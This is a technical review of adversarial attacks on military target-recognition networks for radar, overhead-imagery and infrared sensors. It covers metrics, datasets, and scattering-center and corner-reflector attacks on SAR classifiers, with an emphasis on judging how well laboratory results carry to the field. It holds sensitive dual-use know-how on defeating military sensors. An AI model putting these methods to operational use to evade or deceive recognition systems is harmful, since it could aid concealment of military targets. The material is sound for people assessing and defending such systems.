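# Adversarial attacks on radar, overhead-imagery and infrared target recognition, and how far laboratory results carry to the field

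## What target recognizers do and what it means to attack one

Target recognition algorithms find objects such as vehicles, aircraft and people in sensor data, or identify their type. Military users want them because aircraft, drones and satellites collect far more imagery than analysts can look at. Most current recognizers are deep neural networks, which developers train on large sets of labelled images instead of programming by hand. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a small, carefully computed change to an image can make such a network mislabel it, even though a person would not notice the change. Researchers have since applied such attacks to military and surveillance sensors, and Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, catalogue attacks on radar, visible-light and infrared systems. Whether any of these would work against a sensor in service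 depends first on how that sensor makes its image.

### How the three sensors form an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates the scene with its own microwave pulses. As the aircraft or satellite moves, the radar transmits identical pulses and records each echo from a slightly different position. Software then combines the echoes, including their phase, into a much finer image than the same antenna could produce standing still. Lemeire, Law and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *SAIPAS*, model the process in four steps: the radar transmits a pulse, the scene scatters it, the receiver samples the echo into a grid of delay against position on the flight path, and a focusing algorithm turns the grid into an image. Brightness in the image measures how much energy returned to the radar. The sides of a tank that face the radar are bright, the ground in its shadow returns nothing, and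 colour has no effect.

Small details of shape affect a radar image because the wavelength is only about 3 cm. Engineers who simulated radar images of real vehicles had to copy the position of doors, hatches and small equipment to get a matching echo, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article from a US defence information centre. To alter a radar image, someone has to change how the scene scatters microwaves, for instance by adding a metal object that reflects energy straight back or a covering that absorbs it.

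A visible-light camera records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a gap in the cloud. Its images show colour, texture and shadow, and their detail depends on the ground sample distance, the length on the ground that one pixel covers. Paint, printed sheets and weather all change what the camera records. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) contains satellite scenes of airfields taken with the sun 10.7 to 79 degrees above the horizon. Snow appears in 9.1% of the scenes and cloud in 12.6%. A pattern that works only at noon on dry concrete would fail in many of these scenes.

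Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects emit. How bright a surface looks depends on its temperature and its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly it radiates at a given temperature. For *LLVIP*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2021) photographed pedestrians on dark streets with a camera sensitive to wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. The pedestrians had clear outlines but almost no texture inside them. An attacker can therefore use heat, insulation, and surfaces of unusual emissivity, but ordinary ink on a sheet at a uniform temperature may barely show.

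### Finding an object and naming it

Detection means finding an object somewhere in a scene. Classification means naming the type of an object already located. Researchers score the two separately, and the scores differ even for the same network. In *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (2016), Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues trained a network to classify small image patches by whether they contained a car, and it was right 99.14% of the time. They then swept the same network across ten whole scenes containing 260 cars. It found 250 of them and raised about 20 false alarms.

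Naming objects also seems to suffer more than finding them when the training images differ from the test images. Shermeyer's team measured a standard detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. After training on real satellite images, the detector scored 96.8 for finding aircraft and 92.2 when it also had to name their civil role. After training on simulated images alone, the scores fell to 87.0 and 59.1.

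Missing a vehicle and mislabelling it have different consequences for a military user. A missed vehicle never enters an analyst's queue or a count of enemy forces, and nobody has a reason to look again. A mislabelled vehicle still appears on the screen, where a person may correct the label, but until then it misdirects effort. A launcher labelled as a truck gets low priority, and a truck labelled as a launcher may prompt a reconnaissance flight or a strike. Published attacks on radar mostly cause wrong labels, since the usual radar benchmark consists of small images already cropped around one vehicle. Most of the visible-light attacks that Chen and Chu list are attacks on detection. A "90% success rate" (an invented figure) would therefore usually refer to wrong labels in the radar literature and failed detection in the visible-light literature.

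### An input chosen to cause an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen in order to make a model fail. In the original mathematical form, let *f* be the victim model (the detector or classifier under attack), *x* an image and *y* its correct label. The attacker looks for an altered image *x*′ such that

*f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, while ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the distance between the altered image and the original, and ε is a small limit on that distance that keeps the change invisible. Attacks that involve objects usually replace this limit with a different one. The change can be as strong as the attacker likes, but it must stay within a patch of a certain size or be something a real object could cause.

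Adversarial examples differ from noise because an attacker chooses them. Sensors and weather often cause errors without an attacker. In drone infrared images, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, found naturally occurring "ghost shadows" where no vehicle stood, and ordinary rectangular objects that resemble vehicles when colour is missing. Random clutter also does much less harm than optimized clutter. Lemeire's group simulated metal reflectors around vehicles in radar images. Optimized reflectors misled a classifier in 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right, compared with 7.4% when the same number were scattered at random, still covering all directions.

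Ordinary camouflage is meant to hide an object from human observers. Its designer tries to lower the object's contrast with its surroundings or break up its outline, and needs no knowledge of any algorithm. An adversarial pattern targets a recognition algorithm, so it can be conspicuous to people. The simulated reflectors show up as bright spots, and Lemeire and colleagues argue that radar attackers have little need for subtlety because people find SAR images hard to read.

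In practice, the effect of an adversarial pattern is hard to separate from the effect of covering the target. A patterned sheet laid over a truck hides part of the truck whatever its pattern, and a plain tarpaulin might work nearly as well. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter needs a size-matched control, meaning an object of the same size in the same place with no optimized content.

### Three grades of evidence

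In a digital attack, the researcher changes the image after the sensor has formed it. Chen and Chu describe an example in which den Hollander and colleagues (2020) pasted adversarial patches onto images of military targets. The patches hid the targets from a detector far better than patches of noise did. Such experiments are cheap and repeatable, and they show that the model has a weakness, but they leave out the effects of printing, lighting and the air between target and camera.

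A simulated physical attack is stricter. The researcher allows only changes that an object in the scene could cause, and computes their effect on the image without building anything. In the reflector study, for example, the simulation models each bounce of the microwaves inside a reflector and the radar's own processing. It omits echoes that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle, and it does not account for one object blocking the radar's view of another.

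Only a physical attack puts a real object in front of a real sensor. For visible light, Chen and Chu cite Du and colleagues (2022), who placed patches on or near the target and interfered with a detector working from a drone's viewpoint. For radar, Lemeire and colleagues report that no one has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. They add that the literature nonetheless classes simulated attacks as "physical adversarial attacks", so an assessor can infer very little from the word "physical" in a radar paper's title.

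### Two grades of attacker knowledge

A white-box attacker knows the victim model's internals and can work out how any change to the input will affect its output. Without that knowledge, a black-box attacker often prepares the attack on a surrogate model and hopes it will also work on the victim. The reflector study includes both kinds of attack. The 69.1% is a white-box result against a classifier called AConvNet. In the black-box case, reflector arrangements prepared on AConvNet misled a different network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time.

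Keeping the model secret may still be useful. Both networks had learned from the same radar dataset, other pairings did worse, and the simulated attacker knew the radar's specifications. An adversary in the field might have none of these advantages.

### The datasets behind the results

Most published results come from a few public datasets, because operational imagery is largely secret and collecting new radar imagery requires flying a radar. The oldest of these datasets is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which US defence agencies produced in the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition use it.

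| Dataset | Year | Sensor | Contents | Resolution or image size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 1995 | Airborne SAR | 14,557 images of 10 military vehicle types | 0.3 m | Liu and colleagues |
| COWC | 2016 | Overhead visible light | 32,716 cars in six places | 0.15 m per pixel | Mundhenk and colleagues |
| RarePlanes | 2020 | Satellite visible light | 14,707 real aircraft in 253 scenes, plus simulated ones | 0.31–0.39 m per pixel | Shermeyer and colleagues |
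| LLVIP | 2021 | Street cameras, visible and thermal | 15,488 image pairs with pedestrians | 1280 × 720 pixels (thermal) | Jia and colleagues |
| DroneVehicle | 2021 | Drone cameras, visible and infrared | 28,439 image pairs, 953,087 labelled vehicles | 840 × 712 pixels | Sun and colleagues |

MSTAR is the only one of the five built around military ground vehicles, and it has the worst known flaw. Each vehicle sits in the centre of its image on grass, and all the public images of a given type show the same physical scene from different directions, so a network can learn the ground instead of the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) reports that a modern network scored 99.1% on the full images. Shaya then trained and tested it with the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image blanked out, leaving a thin frame of grass. It still identified the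 missing vehicle type 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. This is a single-author preprint, but the result agrees with two decades of earlier warnings. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trace the effect to clutter whose texture and relative brightness match between training and test images.

If a classifier relies partly on the grass around a vehicle, an attack that adds bright objects to the grass may work by disrupting that cue, and it could have less effect on a classifier that had learned to recognize the vehicle itself. Accuracy on unattacked test images is also a poor guide to accuracy in the field. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar set with 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, Shaya's network scored 90.8% when training and test images came from the same scenes and 22.8% when the test scenes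 were new.

Classifiers seem to generalize better to new locations with overhead images of cars. A network that Mundhenk's group trained without any images from Utah still classified 98.89% of Utah patches correctly, though detecting whether a patch contains a car is far easier than identifying which of 40 vehicles it shows. COWC still differs from operational use because it contains civilian cars and deliberately leaves out large trucks. RarePlanes comes closer because its labels include bombers, fighters and military transports, but its look angles range from 3.2 to 29.6 degrees, which excludes the view of a sensor that looks sideways from a distance.

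The infrared datasets are a poorer match for target recognition in the field. LLVIP shows pedestrians at medium distance on city streets between 6 and 10 p.m., and Jia's group calls it unsuitable for small, distant targets. DroneVehicle has the right viewpoint, but its vehicles are cars, vans, buses and two kinds of truck in urban traffic.

Recognizers built for actual use may not resemble the public models. Sandia, a US national laboratory, has described an identifier that runs on board the radar, covers a demonstration set of 34 military ground vehicles and was trained entirely on simulated images. An attack tuned to a ten-type MSTAR classifier has not been tested on a system like that, and could be stronger or weaker against one.

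### Questions to ask of a claimed attack

An assessor can take them in this order:

1. What does the attack success rate count? It should be the share of targets recognized without the attack that the model misses or misnames with it, next to the same figure for a size-matched control.
2. What grade of evidence exists for this particular sensor? A printed patch photographed from a drone is no evidence about radar, and a simulated reflector is no evidence about a thermal camera.
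3. At what range, resolution and viewing angles did the attack work, and does the sensor in question operate there?
4. What did the attacker know about the model and about the sensor, and could a real adversary know it?
5. What field test would settle the matter, with which controls?

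## How to read a reported attack success rate

Researchers report the effect of an attack in at least five ways, and the same trial can give very different figures depending on the one used. An attack success rate is a share of targets, while other metrics measure the detector's overall accuracy or only its confidence. Two papers that report an "attack success rate" may still divide by different totals or define a detection differently.

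### The measures in use

Attack success rate (ASR) is the easiest measure to interpret. If *A* is the set of targets that the victim model recognizes without the attack, then

ASR = (targets in *A* that the model misses or misnames under attack) ÷ (all targets in *A*).

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use this definition for printable patterns on vehicle roofs. When *A* is empty, they call the rate undefined instead of zero, because there were no detections for the attack to remove.

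Average precision is more common in digital tests. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found that nearly all the patch attacks they reviewed relied on it. It combines precision *P*, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real objects that it finds:

*P* = TP ÷ (TP + FP), *R* = TP ÷ (TP + FN),

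where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed objects. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over object types. The effect of an attack is then AP without the attack minus AP with it. Because false alarms lower precision, AP can fall even when the detector still finds everything. Cao and colleagues show images in which mAP drops almost to zero although the detector still puts a box on some part of every person.

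A third group of measures uses the objectness score *s*, the detector's confidence that a region holds any object. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, defined two of them. Writing *s*′ for the score with the patch present, the average objectness reduction rate (AORR) and the objectness score ratio (OSR) are

AORR = average over objects of (*s* − *s*′) ÷ *s*,

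OSR = (average *s*′ over frames with the patch) ÷ (average *s* over frames without it).

A stronger attack raises AORR and lowers OSR, so a value of 0.8 means a strong attack if it is an AORR and a weak one if it is an OSR. Calculating AORR requires the same image with and without the patch, which is easy to produce on a computer. Outdoors, the light, the camera and the car all shift between recordings. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives this as the reason for comparing averages in outdoor tests.

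Papers on classifiers often report a fooling rate, which usually means the share of images whose label changes under attack:

fooling rate = (images with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ÷ (all images).

Here *f*(*x*) is whatever label the model gave before the attack, right or wrong. An image the model had already mislabelled therefore counts as fooled if the attack changes its label, even to the right one. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, uses "fooling event" differently, to mean a detection that overlaps the patch. The detector has reported something extra and may not have missed anything. *Segment and Complete* (2021) gives a "targeted attack success rate" of 7.97% on the same photographs for an undefended detector. That figure also measures how often the patch makes false objects appear, rather than how often it hides real ones.

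Different measures can rank two attacks differently. Woo and Lee optimized one roof patch with simulated weather and one without. The weather patch lowered mAP from a clean score of 56.22 to 4.10, and the other lowered it to 5.98, so the weather patch was slightly stronger by mAP. It was much weaker by objectness reduction, at 53.76% against 72.59%. Readers cannot convert one measure into the other without the scores for each object, which papers rarely publish.

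### Lower confidence and lost detections

A detector reports a box only when its confidence score reaches a preset threshold, so lowering the score prevents a detection only if the score falls below that threshold. In an invented example, one patch lowers the score of every vehicle from 0.90 to 0.55, and another, tried on harder images, lowers it from 0.60 to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.50, the first patch hides no vehicles and the second hides all of them, even though the first has the larger objectness reduction (39% against 25%).

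The same caution applies to the outdoor results of Du and colleagues, whose objectness ratios ranged from 0.197 to 0.748 depending on the car, the patch position and the light. A ratio of 0.748 would lower a score of 0.90 to about 0.67, which is still a detection at the usual settings. Du's group also defined the normalized detection rate, which addresses this problem. It is the share of frames in which the score reaches a threshold τ with the patch, divided by the same share without it. They plotted the rate over a range of thresholds, so an assessor can read off the value at a particular sensor's threshold.

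Detection thresholds differ between papers for reasons unrelated to any sensor. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) uses 0.3 because it is the default in a software toolbox, and *APRICOT* uses 0.30 for much the same reason, whereas Shrestha and colleagues require 0.50. In three successful attacks that Shrestha's group chose as illustrations, the hidden vehicles still scored between 0.42 and 0.49, down from between 0.57 and 0.90. All three would still have counted as detections at a threshold of 0.30. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms might therefore recover such vehicles by lowering the threshold.

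### How closely a box must fit

Researchers also need a rule for deciding whether a predicted box belongs to a real object. Most use intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and require at least 0.50. Under this rule, a box around the front half of a truck may count as a miss, and so may several small boxes that together cover the whole truck.

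Cao and colleagues tested how much the rule matters, using photographs of pedestrians. One existing patch had a success rate of 52.28% under the usual rule, but 36.16% when a person counted as hidden only if no predicted box touched them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the stricter measure also scores whole images instead of individual persons, and counts an image as a success if even one person in it disappears. In another pairing of models, the stricter measure gave the higher rate, 35.34% against 30.32%, presumably because of this change from persons to images.

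The right rule for a military sensor depends on how the box is used. An analyst who sees a box on half a truck will look at the truck, so the attack has failed. An automatic count could still be wrong if the detector splits one truck into three boxes. mAP scores often require a closer fit than either rule. For example, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. It also reports separate rates for each type of attack because it finds mAP and average recall inadequate on their own.

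### Which targets enter the rate

The choice of denominator can change a result as much as the attack does. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) divides by the number of objects the detector found in the clean images, and gives separate rates for small, medium and large objects. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) divides by the number of all real objects. Its "disappearance rate" includes objects the detector would have missed anyway, so a poor detector can have a high rate even without an attack.

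The clean-detection denominator removes those misses, but it leaves the effect of covering part of the vehicle. Subtracting the rate for the size-matched control removes that effect too, and gives the net success rate:

net = ASR with the attack − ASR with the control.

In an invented trial with 1,000 vehicles, the detector finds 800 when nothing covers them. With an adversarial patch on the roof, it misses 500 of those 800, a raw rate of 62.5%. With a plain board of the same size, it misses 200 of the 800, a control rate of 25%. The net rate is the difference, 37.5 percentage points, and the board alone accounts for two fifths of the raw rate.

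If the author divides by all 1,000 vehicles, the claim changes. Assume that the 200 vehicles missed at the start stay missed throughout:

| Invented trial: share missed | Bare vehicle | Plain board | Patch | Patch minus board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 800 detected clean | 0% | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5 points |
| Of all 1,000, new misses only | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Of all 1,000, every miss | 20% | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

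In the invented trial, one author could truthfully write that the detector missed 70% of patched vehicles, and another that the pattern added 30 points to the miss rate. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses another measure, attack gain, which subtracts the miss rate with no patch. Here it would be 70 − 20 = 50 points. This is better than the raw 70%, but it still includes misses that a plain board would have caused.

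Unoptimized control patches can have a large effect on detection. In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern on the roof cut mAP from 56.22 to 20.01, about 70% of the fall that their optimized roof patches caused. They conclude that the optimized patterns caused most of the drop, but for roof patches their objectness figures support this better than their mAP figures do. Du and colleagues found that random patterns reduced objectness by 22% to 51% in digital tests. Their outdoor recordings compare patched cars only with bare ones, so they don't show how much of the outdoor effect came from the paper sheet itself.

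The net rate also depends on what is used as the control. An infrared experiment with light bulbs, described later, used a blank board, while Shrestha's group used an unoptimized printed design. One of the group's patches had a net rate of 12.7 points against that design, but the rate would have been 4.5 points against a grey square. If a report mentions "a control" without describing it, readers can't tell what kind of comparison was made.

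A sensor can be vulnerable even when the net rate is low. The net rate measures only how much the optimization contributed to the raw rate, which is how often the vehicle disappeared. If a plain board hides a quarter of the vehicles, an adversary can exploit that weakness without knowing any machine learning, so an assessor should report the control rate as a finding in its own right.

### Best runs and pooled averages

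Optimizing a patch involves random choices, so repeating the procedure gives a different patch with a different score. Shrestha and colleagues ran one procedure three times with identical settings and obtained success rates from 12.7% to 17.2% against the same model. A paper reporting only the best run would give a rate about a third higher than one reporting only the worst. This variation affects rankings even more. In a single run, patches limited to printable colours beat patches with an idealized colour set on all six models of one kind. After three runs of each, the lead was clear on three models, uncertain on two and slightly reversed on the sixth.

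Some authors deliberately highlight their highest success rate. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020) does this by highlighting the most successful attack setting for each dataset. This is sensible in a paper that proposes a defence, because the defence should be tested against the strongest attack available. But the figure probably overestimates what one adversary with one patch would achieve.

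A success rate pooled over many camera positions can overstate or understate how well an attack works from any one of them. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches on signs and household objects from many positions and measured an overall success rate of 45.26%. When they grouped the photographs by distance and angle, the rates ranged from 0.19% to 66.89%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of positions, and other positions could have produced 20% or 60% with the same patches.

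### One frame and one pass

Most published rates are for single images, but a drone watching a road records many frames of each vehicle. If an analyst needs to see the vehicle only once, even a high miss rate per frame may not protect it. If frames were independent, a detector that misses a vehicle in 90% of frames would still find it at least once in 96% of 30-frame passes.

Video systems also use a tracker, software that links detections in successive frames into a path for each object. If the detector misses an object, the tracker typically predicts where it has gone and keeps its path open for a set number of frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) examined this on road video with the limit set at 60 frames, or two seconds. An attack that only hid the object had to succeed in 60 consecutive frames to be sure of defeating the tracker. Shorter runs worked at most about 25%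 of the time. If frames were independent, an attack with a 95% success rate per frame would succeed in all 60 frames of a given stretch less than 5% of the time, and one with a 99% rate would do so only about 55% of the time.

Real frames are not independent, because a vehicle keeps roughly the same angle and lighting from one frame to the next. Misses therefore tend to come in runs, and this arithmetic underestimates how often long gaps occur. An adversary may also attack the tracker directly. In the same study, an attack designed to mislead the tracker's prediction needed only two or three frames on average. If a tracker needs several detections to open a track, an attack that leaves only scattered ones could prevent the track from starting.

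Evidence on whole systems comes mainly from self-driving cars. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that earlier studies had mostly scored misses per frame and had left out tracking and the rest of the vehicle's software. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that some attacks succeed against the model but have no effect on the system around it. An assessor therefore has good reason to discount per-frame rates for a video sensor, though not by any fixed amount. A satellite or radar that takes one image per pass has no tracker to compensate for a missed detection, and its rate per image is its rate per pass.

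### What a report must state

An assessor can use a published number only if the report gives:

1. The measure and its formula, and whether success means a missed target, a wrong label or a false object.
2. The number of targets, how many the model recognized without the attack, and which of the two is the denominator.
3. The confidence threshold and the overlap rule.
4. The result for a size-matched control, and what that control looked like.
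5. The number of optimization runs, whether the figure is their average or the best of them, and the results by viewing condition.
6. The unit of scoring (object, image, frame or pass) and, for video, how many missed frames the tracker tolerates.

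## Attacks on radar image classifiers, from altered pixels to simulated reflectors

Researchers have made attacks on radar classifiers more realistic in stages. They started by altering the pixels of finished images, then allowed only changes that an added object could cause, and later simulated the radar's image formation as well. Most studies test on MSTAR, so success usually means that the classifier gives a wrong label. Reported success rates have tended to fall as restrictions tightened, from nearly 100% for unrestricted pixel changes to about 70% for reflectors that have to work from any direction.

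### Pixel changes guided by the gradient

A classifier's loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is, and is high when the classifier gives the correct label little confidence. Developers train a network by adjusting its internal weights until the loss is low. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image until the loss is high. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in one step:

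*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)),

where *f* is the classifier, *x* the image and *y* its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount ε. An MSTAR image cropped to 88 × 88 pixels has 7,744 of them, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times within a fixed limit. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that alters the label.

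Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, compared these attacks on eight networks, using 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight classified correctly. With changes of less than one grey level out of 255, FGSM caused misclassification in 32.2% of cases on average and PGD in 42.4%. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which had no such limit, reached 96.1% and 99.8%. Results varied widely between networks, with PGD succeeding every time against MobileNetV2, a compact general-purpose network, but only 2.3% of the time against AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images.

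Most of these attacks are also fragile. Peng's group passed the attacked images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 99.8% to 1.1%, and that of DeepFool from 96.1% to 4.4%. The rate for an attack that alters the speckle, the grain that covers every radar image, fell only from 80.0% to 69.2%. Many radar users routinely filter out speckle, so an assessor should ask whether an attack was tested after filtering.

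### Why a changed pixel may match no object

A small object on the ground appears in a radar image as a blurred spot with fainter sidelobes around it, never as a single bright pixel. The shape of the spot depends on the radar's bandwidth, the length of its flight path and the processing. FGSM raises or lowers each pixel's value independently of its neighbours, so reproducing its pattern on the ground would take thousands of objects with precisely controlled echoes. FGSM also changes pixels in the vehicle's radar shadow, where the radar's pulses don't reach and an object has almost nothing to reflect.

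Timing also limits these attacks, because the attacker calculates the gradient for one particular image, speckle included, and that image doesn't exist until the radar has flown past. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that the attacker would have to break into the radar's own processing to change the pixels afterwards. Someone with that access could delete the vehicle from the image instead of trying to fool the classifier.

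An early attempt at more realism moved the change back to the received signal. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, added the perturbation η to the radar signal *s* before the image-forming step *g*:

*x*′ = *g*(*s* + η).

The resulting image has passed through real processing steps, so its texture is more plausible than that of an image with edited pixels. But the gradient still spreads small changes over the whole signal. Goodwin and colleagues concede that these changes may not match any single feature an adversary could add to a target, such as a bolt, a groove or an antenna. An attacker who wants to design such a feature needs a model that starts from objects.

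### The scattering center model

At high radar frequencies, the echo of a vehicle is close to the sum of echoes from a limited number of corners, edges, plates and curved surfaces. Radar engineers call these scattering centers. The attributed scattering center model describes the echo of each one with seven numbers. At frequency *F* and viewing angle φ, the echo is

*E*(*F*, φ) = *A* · (j*F*/*F*₀)^α · exp(−j4π*F*(*x* cos φ + *y* sin φ)/*c*) · sinc((2π*F*/*c*) · *l* sin(φ − φ₀)) · exp(−2π*F*γ sin φ),

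where *F*₀ is the radar's centre frequency, *c* is the speed of light and j is the square root of −1.

*A* is the strength of the echo. The exponent α sets how that strength changes with frequency and depends on the object's shape. It is 1 for a corner made of flat plates and 0 for a sphere. The first exponential contains the scatterer's position (*x*, *y*), because a scatterer farther from the radar returns its echo later, which shifts the phase. The sinc term applies to long objects of length *l* and orientation φ₀, which send most of their echo at right angles to their length. For compact objects, *l* is zero and γ describes a gradual change in strength with viewing angle.

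To turn these numbers into an image, the researcher calculates *E* over the radar's range of frequencies and angles, resamples the values onto a rectangular grid, and applies an inverse Fourier transform. This produces a spot or streak with the blur and sidelobes that the radar would give it. An attacker who can choose only the seven numbers has far less freedom than one who can edit thousands of pixels, but any spot or streak made this way looks like the echo of an object.

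### Adding one to three scatterers

Dang and colleagues made the first attack of this kind in 2021, according to Peng's group, and fooled a two-class classifier 42% of the time. Peng and colleagues then built the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), which has become the usual baseline. For a set of scatterers Θ with simulated image *I*(Θ), it seeks

max over Θ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *I*(Θ)), *y*),

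with limits on the number of scatterers and on each of the seven parameters. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle. The algorithm starts from many random arrangements and follows the gradient from each one, sometimes accepting a step that makes things worse so that it doesn't get stuck.

Adding one scatterer fooled the eight networks in 53.7% of cases on average. Adding two raised the rate to 77.1%, and adding three raised it to 87.2%. The one-scatterer rate ranged from 39.5% on MobileNetV2 to 67.3% on AlexNet, an older general-purpose network. These attacks also survive filtering better than most pixel attacks. After a median filter, the one-scatterer rate was still 40.1% and the three-scatterer rate 62.7%. Peng's group counted only images that every network had recognized beforehand, so existing errors did not count as successes. But they report no rate for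 scatterers placed without optimization, so readers cannot calculate how much the optimization contributed.

The three-scatterer arrangements transferred poorly, succeeding only 25.7% of the time on average against networks they weren't optimized for. The attacker also had little control over the outcome, because each vehicle type tended to be misclassified as the same two to five wrong types on every network. Most bulldozers, for example, were labeled as a truck, an anti-aircraft gun or a tank, whereas an adversary might want a tank to be labeled as a bulldozer.

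Two smaller experiments by Peng's group bear on how far the headline rates apply to real objects. The first compared scatterer shapes. Attacks using long shapes, such as edges and cylinders, succeeded 57.5% of the time, while those using compact shapes succeeded only about 22% of the time. Later work relies mostly on corner reflectors, which are compact, so the average SMGAA rate may be a poor forecast for them. The second experiment let the scatterer exceed the vehicle's brightest point by half a decibel, which raised the success rate with one scatterer from 45.6% to 69.0%. Many systems scale each image by its brightest pixel, so a slightly brighter object dims everything else. A sensor with a fixed brightness scale might not have this weakness.

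### Which of these scatterers could exist

SMGAA works best when it starts its search on the vehicle or in its shadow. In a test on 100 images, attacks with one scatterer succeeded 45.6% of the time from those starting points and 20.9% of the time from the surrounding ground. Peng's group mapped the most vulnerable places, which included the shadows and the sides of the vehicle. A shadow gives the classifier an outline of the vehicle, so a bright spot inside it is probably confusing. But an object placed there receives almost no radar energy, so it can't produce the spot.

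Ye's group, which included US Army researchers, built the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) to remove this flaw. They added a term to the objective that rewards scatterers for staying on the vehicle:

max over Θ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *I*(Θ)), *y*) + (λ/*N*) · Σ *S*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*).

Here *N* is the number of scatterers and λ sets the weight of the new term. The score *S* is highest everywhere on the vehicle and drops steeply outside it. While a scatterer is on the vehicle, *S* is constant, so the algorithm adjusts the scatterer's position only to fool the classifier. If the scatterer drifts off, the drop in *S* pushes it back. Ye and colleagues also justify the restriction by noting that a shadow moves when the radar's direction changes, while an object fixed to the vehicle stays with it.

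They tested one, two and three scatterers against nine classifiers. They also compared OTSA with SMGAA after deleting every SMGAA scatterer that lay off the vehicle. OTSA had clearly higher success rates, shown only as bars without printed values. The result is hard to dispute but not very informative, because SMGAA had optimized its scatterers for positions the test didn't allow. The sample was also only 100 images, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points.

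OTSA shares its predecessor's main weakness. In both attacks, the attacker solves a new problem for each image, and so must know exactly where the radar will be. Ye's group acknowledges that its method covers only fixed directions and stationary targets.

SMGAA's way of combining images is also somewhat questionable. Peng's group adds the brightness of the scatterer's image to the brightness of the vehicle's image, on the grounds that the Fourier transform is linear. That is true of the complex image, which records amplitude and phase, but the classifier receives only brightness. When two echoes fall in the same resolution cell (the smallest area the radar can separate), the radar adds them as waves. Echoes of amplitude 1 and 0.5 can combine to anything between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on phase, whereas adding brightness always gives 1.5.

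### What a corner reflector returns

A corner reflector is a physical version of these scatterers, made of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar wave that bounces off all three plates leaves in the direction it came from, so a small reflector can look as bright as a much larger object.

Its brightness depends strongly on size and wavelength. In the model that Lemeire and colleagues use for SAIPAS, the echo's amplitude is proportional to the current on the lit part of the plates, added up over their area, and inversely proportional to wavelength. For a reflector with edges of length *a*, seen from its best direction, amplitude therefore grows as *a*²/λ, where λ is now the wavelength, and power grows as

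*P* ∝ *a*⁴/λ².

Doubling the reflector's edge length multiplies the returned power by 16. Halving the radar's wavelength multiplies it by four, so the same reflector returns quite different amounts of power in different radar bands.

The strength of the echo depends on direction because the plates have to reflect the wave onto each other. Away from the best direction, less of the final plate receives the wave, so the echo weakens. SAIPAS adds up fifteen possible paths through the reflector, with one, two or three bounces. It treats the echo as negligible outside a 90-degree sector, so covering a full circle takes at least four reflectors.

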